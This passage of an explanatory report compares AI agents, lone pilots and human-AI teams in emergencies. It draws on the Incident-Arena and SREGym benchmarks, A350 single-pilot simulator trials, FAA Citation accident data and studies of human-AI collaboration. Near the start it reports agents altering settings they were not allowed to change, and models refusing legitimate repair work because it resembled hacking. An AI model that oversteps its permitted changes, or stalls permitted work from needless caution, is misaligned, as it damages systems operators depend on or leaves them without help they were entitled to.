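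The Kiro case is one of 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected from public databases. Because the collection contains only incidents, it can't show how often agents cause harm. Incident-Arena provides a better measure. In 448 of its 3,000 runs, or about 15%, the agent failed after changing a setting it wasn't supposed to change. Many older benchmarks don't check for this, so an agent can restore the service, damage something else and still pass.

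The agents would also be too slow for many physical emergencies. In Incident-Arena, the median time to the first correct action was 3.3 minutes. In SREGym, the average time to repair a fault ranged from about 6 to 22 minutes, depending on the agent. The Iberian grid collapsed in less than 90 seconds. An agent might help during the 50 minutes that the Qantas pilots spent on procedures, but these benchmarks don't include aircraft.

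Finally, an outage can disable the agent too. During the AWS outage, engineers had to restore some of their own tools before they could finish the recovery. An agent also needs a connection to its language model, which may run in the data centre that has failed. Fu and colleagues kept that connection open throughout their tests and ran the monitoring tools separately from the broken application. Even so, models sometimes refused to continue because the repair looked like hacking, though trying again usually worked. A harder test would cut off the agent's monitoring data or its language model halfway through a repair, and cut off a human team's tools in the same way.

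## Do people and machines together do better than either alone?

AI agents and human engineers fail in different ways, which suggests that a team of both should do better than either alone. People and machines already share the work in most dangerous systems, so the practical dispute is over which tasks each should do and how many people are needed. The best-documented case is a proposal to let one pilot of a long-haul airliner fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps.

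### The case for one pilot in cruise

European rules require two pilots on all commercial jets. Manufacturers have proposed keeping both on board but letting one leave the cockpit for up to two and a half hours, an arrangement called *extended minimum-crew operations*. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes their argument that cockpits are already so automated that one person can manage a quiet cruise. The autopilot would stay on throughout, a monitoring system would check the remaining pilot for signs of illness or drowsiness, and that pilot would wake the other if something went wrong.

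One pilot may already nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, and then has 20 minutes to wake up properly. The new arrangement would give pilots more opportunities to sleep, but Rutten and colleagues couldn't say whether they would be better rested overall.

Airlines now carry extra pilots on long-haul flights so that some can rest, and the manufacturers want these flights to need fewer pilots. But Rutten and colleagues expected little saving unless regulators also relaxed the limits on working hours, and they found no sign that regulators planned to.

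### Nine crews in an A350 simulator

Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch tested the idea in Munich in September 2024 (*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, 2025). Nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator. In both, the captain left the cockpit and the other pilot, usually a first officer, flew alone.

In one scenario, a hydraulic system overheated about ten minutes later. The lone pilot called the captain back and began the checklist. Just as the captain sat down, the other hydraulic system lost fluid, leaving the aircraft dependent on electrical backups. In the other scenario, a passenger felt dizzy, lost consciousness, seemed to recover and then became critically ill. Meanwhile, bad weather closed Lisbon, the most obvious airport for an early landing.

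The captain was not supposed to act or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call. This delay allowed for *sleep inertia*, the period of poor thinking after waking.

In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot diverted before the captain was back on duty, and in four of those the crew later corrected the first choice of airport. In six of the eight, the pilot decided before the captain had returned to the seat, and the crew corrected two of those decisions. One of the two was a clear mistake, because the pilot had chosen Lisbon without noticing that it was closed. The other crew changed to an airport with a longer runway and better weather, so the first choice may have been safe but not the best.

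Waiting for the captain also had a disadvantage. One pilot who faced the double hydraulic failure kept flying towards Iceland until the captain could take part, which took the aircraft further from the British airports.

The lone pilots gave the hydraulic failures a median rating of 7.9 out of 10 for mental demand, compared with 3.0 for the medical scenario, and two gave the maximum. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because this set off another warning. All nine still carried out the hydraulic checklists correctly.

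A second pilot didn't catch everything. Three crews calculated their landing distance without reverse thrust, although the reversers still worked. That left London, about an hour further away, as the only suitable airport, while the aircraft's display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible. The researchers couldn't establish whether these crews had forgotten reverse thrust or deliberately left it out of the calculation as a safety margin.

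Rutten and colleagues stress that nine crews are too few to estimate how often such mistakes would happen. The study also had no comparison group of crews with both pilots in the cockpit throughout, so we can't tell how many of the corrected decisions two pilots would have got right the first time. The test may also have been too easy in some ways. The captains had not really slept, everyone knew that something would interrupt the rest period, and in six of the nine hydraulic runs the captain began helping before the 15 minutes were up.

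The experiment's biggest limitation for novel failure combinations is that the aircraft diagnosed the failures itself. Its display showed both faults and listed what to do, so the pilots mainly had to follow checklists and choose an airport. Several crews suggested that a less clear failure would have been harder. Airbus had also prepared for this combination of two hydraulic faults. The experiment is therefore useful evidence about decisions under pressure, but provides little evidence of how one or two pilots would work out something nobody had foreseen.

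### What the second pilot adds

The final report by Rutten and colleagues identifies several jobs that nobody has yet shown a machine can do as well as a second pilot. One is noticing that the other pilot is ill. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 30 seconds to four minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. A computer that looks for strange commands would be little help in cruise, when a healthy pilot may give no commands for a long time.

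A second pilot also checks the first pilot's work. A computer can check predictable tasks, such as whether the pilot is about to shut down the wrong engine, but not every decision. This limit matters more in unforeseen states, because the hardest failures to detect are those in which no alarm sounds and the false data look plausible. For example, a fake satellite signal can shift the aircraft's displayed position.

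Tiredness is a problem for both sides of the argument. In another simulator experiment from the same project, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the one-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey of 7,200 pilots, 76% of whom reported at least one "microsleep" on duty in the previous month. A pilots' association commissioned the survey, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer. But if the figure is even roughly right, pilots need more rest, and leaving one of them alone is risky.

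If each pilot were asleep for 0.1% of the cruise, a pilot alone for two and a half hours would be asleep for nine seconds on average. If two pilots dozed off independently, both would be asleep at the same time for only about a hundredth of a second. The real benefit is smaller because both have usually worked through the same night.

EASA concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that one-pilot cruise was as safe as flying with two. That doesn't show that one-pilot cruise is dangerous. Manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of their new systems, so they couldn't judge how well those systems would replace a second pilot. But regulators reasonably expect the people proposing a change to show that it's safe.

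Pilots' unions want to rule out the change. ALPA and its international counterpart lead a campaign called Safety Starts with 2, which the International Transport Workers' Federation joined in December 2026, according to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. They argue that two pilots check each other's work, share the load in an emergency and can replace each other, and that the proposal is really about cutting costs. The unions also have an interest in protecting pilots' jobs. Their new film includes accounts of flights on which the second pilot made the difference, but like any collection of rescues, these accounts leave out the flights on which a second pilot didn't help.

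### Accident rates with one pilot and two

Small business jets might seem to offer a direct comparison, because some fly with one pilot and others with two. For about 40 years, the FAA granted exemptions that let one person fly certain older Cessna Citations designed for a crew of two. It ended this policy in September 2026.

The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) reports that, over 18 years, certain older Citation jets flown by one pilot had about twice the accident rate of other small Citations also flown by one pilot. This suggests that the older jets are harder to fly alone, but it doesn't show that a second pilot would halve the risk.

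A month later, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford made the more relevant comparison, saying that the accident record of Citations flown by one pilot under the exemption was more than twice that of two-pilot operations (AIN, *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion*, 2026). Business aviation groups had already asked the FAA to release the data behind its decision (Ryan, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*, 2026).

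The accident rate in the FAA's notice is also per aircraft, not per hour of flying. If the older jets each flew twice as many hours as the others, the two groups would have the same hourly accident rate. If they flew half as many, the older jets' hourly rate would be four times as high.

Another possible explanation for some of the extra accidents is poor training, rather than the lack of a second pilot. The FAA found incomplete records, improper tests and some falsified records among the companies and examiners that qualified pilots to fly these jets alone. In one category of training provider, 13 of the 14 exemption holders lost their exemption or could not extend it.

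Business Jet Traveler's *Are Two Pilots Safer Than One?* (2026) concludes that two pilots usually have fewer accidents than one, except in a handful of business jet models. It also reports that aircraft flown by their owners have proportionally more accidents than the same types flown by one professional pilot. Owners are more likely to fly alone than company crews are, so simply comparing accident rates for one and two pilots doesn't separate the effect of the number of pilots from that of their experience.

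The accident data favour two pilots, but they don't reliably show how much a second pilot helps. They also come from small jets with one pilot aboard for the whole flight, whereas the airliner proposal would have a colleague asleep nearby.

As of late 2026, one-pilot cruise is still a proposal. EASA wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the crew, and to prove its benefits in ordinary two-pilot flying first. One early example is an AI system that helps crews compare options. Its developer says the pilot "remains the decision-maker" (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

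### When do people and AI do better together?

A person and a machine working together can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the machine alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) therefore compared each combination with whichever of the two did better alone. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

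They measured the difference with *Hedges' g*, which is roughly

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the better partner) / standard deviation of the scores

A negative value means that adding the other partner made the result worse.

| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| Combination against the better partner, all tasks | −0.23 |
| Tasks where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| Tasks where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |
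| Making decisions | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |
| Combination against people alone, all tasks | +0.64 |

For example, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and an AI system 73%, but together they reached 90%. For spotting fake hotel reviews, an AI system was right 73% of the time and people 55%, but together they were right only 69% of the time.

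A person and a machine together can do worse than the machine alone. Suppose the machine answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, the person answers 70 correctly, and their mistakes are independent. On average, both are right on 63 questions, only the machine is right on 27, only the person is right on 7, and both are wrong on 3. If the person makes the final decision, the pair does better than the machine alone only if the person overrules it on more of the 7 questions than of the 27. If the person overrules it on 5 of the 7 and 8 of the 27, the pair answers 87 questions correctly.

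Experiments with language models have given mixed results since then. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a 2025 trial by the same group with 92 doctors, found that the model raised doctors' scores on treatment decisions by about 6.5 points. That brought them level with the model alone. GPT-4 is now very old, so doctors might add even less to a current model.

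These results suggest that putting a person in charge doesn't always improve on a good machine. But they come mostly from tasks with many similar examples, where the machine's usual accuracy is a good guide to how far to trust it. In an unforeseen state, a machine that is normally right 90% of the time may be right much less often. A person could then do better than the machine, but only if they realise the situation has changed. Vaccaro and colleagues' results also mostly concern one arrangement, since a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's advice in more than 95% of the systems they studied.

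### The machine acts and a person supervises

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes several ways to divide the work in critical infrastructure between people and machines. In one, the machine runs the system while a person watches and can take over. Most airliners in cruise work like this, as does the cooling plant.

This arrangement makes good use of the machine's speed and consistency, but a sudden unforeseen state is its weak point. The supervisor has to notice the problem, get back to the controls and understand what is happening, perhaps with skills that have faded from lack of use. These steps can take very different lengths of time:

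| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| A driver takes back control of an automated car | 2.7 seconds on average |
| The driver's steering becomes stable again | 35–40 seconds |
| A pilot notices a colleague's subtle incapacitation | 90 seconds on average |
| A captain returned to the cockpit in the A350 experiment | About 3 minutes |
| The captain was allowed to act in that experiment | 15 minutes |
| Sleep inertia wears off | Up to 35 minutes |

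The first figure is from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies, and the second is from *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), a driving simulator experiment. So a quick response to an alarm doesn't mean a driver has full control, let alone that they understand an unfamiliar fault.

Some emergencies leave too little time for a person to step in. If an airliner suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can think clearly for only about 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, recognise the problem and put on a mask within that time. Even an alert supervisor could have done little during the Iberian blackout.

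### A person acts and the machine advises

Keeping a person in control avoids the handover, because that person already knows what the system has been doing. A program that advises them can also catch ordinary oversights. Pilots in the A350 experiment suggested one that would recommend airports after checking the weather, runway lengths and the aircraft's faults. It could have warned the pilot who chose Lisbon that the airport was closed.

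When a machine only advises, the person's speed limits the response. A plant operator has time to ask for advice about a tank that will overheat in an hour, but a power grid can fail before anyone reads a recommendation. Requiring a person to approve each action causes the same delay, and requests can also queue, as they did when Waymo's remote staff received too many.

The machine's advice may also be wrong in a situation its designers did not foresee. The Qantas 32 crew rejected a fuel transfer because they knew about a leak that the procedure didn't account for. The copilot on Air France 447 probably followed display bars that indicated a climb. Both crews had the authority to ignore the machine, but only the Qantas pilots recognised that they should. A system that shows which readings it used would make bad advice easier to recognise, though someone would still need the time and knowledge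 to check those readings.

### Switching according to the situation

A more flexible arrangement, in which the machine handles some situations and a person handles others, can work well when the machine can sort the cases reliably. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, an AI system sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that this approach found 29% more cancers than the usual two readings and reduced the reading work by 44%. But the trial didn't test the AI system alone, and nobody had to decide within seconds.

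Sharma and Pursiainen would give machines full control when people are too slow, and leave people in command of unexpected crises. This rule is sensible for many jobs, but its two parts conflict when a crisis is both fast and unexpected, as in the Iberian blackout. They argue for their scheme but report no experiment testing it.

Someone or something also has to recognise when to switch. In the A350's hydraulic scenario, an alarm gave a clear signal to call the captain, and all nine pilots called within about three and a half minutes. The medical scenario had no such signal. Four pilots called the captain after the first or second message about the passenger, while five waited until the doctor asked for an immediate landing. An unforeseen state may be more like the medical scenario, because nobody has written an alarm for it. A detector for unfamiliar inputs could help, but it might miss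 some.

The machine can make switching safer by entering a fallback state, which gives people time to work out what is wrong. This works if

time the fallback state lasts > time to bring in a person + time to diagnose and repair

Suppose the cooling plant's automatic cutoff keeps the tank safe for an hour. An operator who needs 15 minutes to arrive and 30 to find the half-shut valve has enough time. If the cutoff keeps it safe for only 20 minutes, the same operator will be too late, however skilled they are.

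In the A350 experiment, the autopilot kept the aircraft steady after both hydraulic systems failed, which gave the lone pilots time to work on the problem. Rutten and colleagues consider an autopilot that keeps working through failures essential for cruising with one pilot. The copilots of Air France 447 lost their autopilot, so they had to fly the aeroplane and diagnose the fault at the same time.
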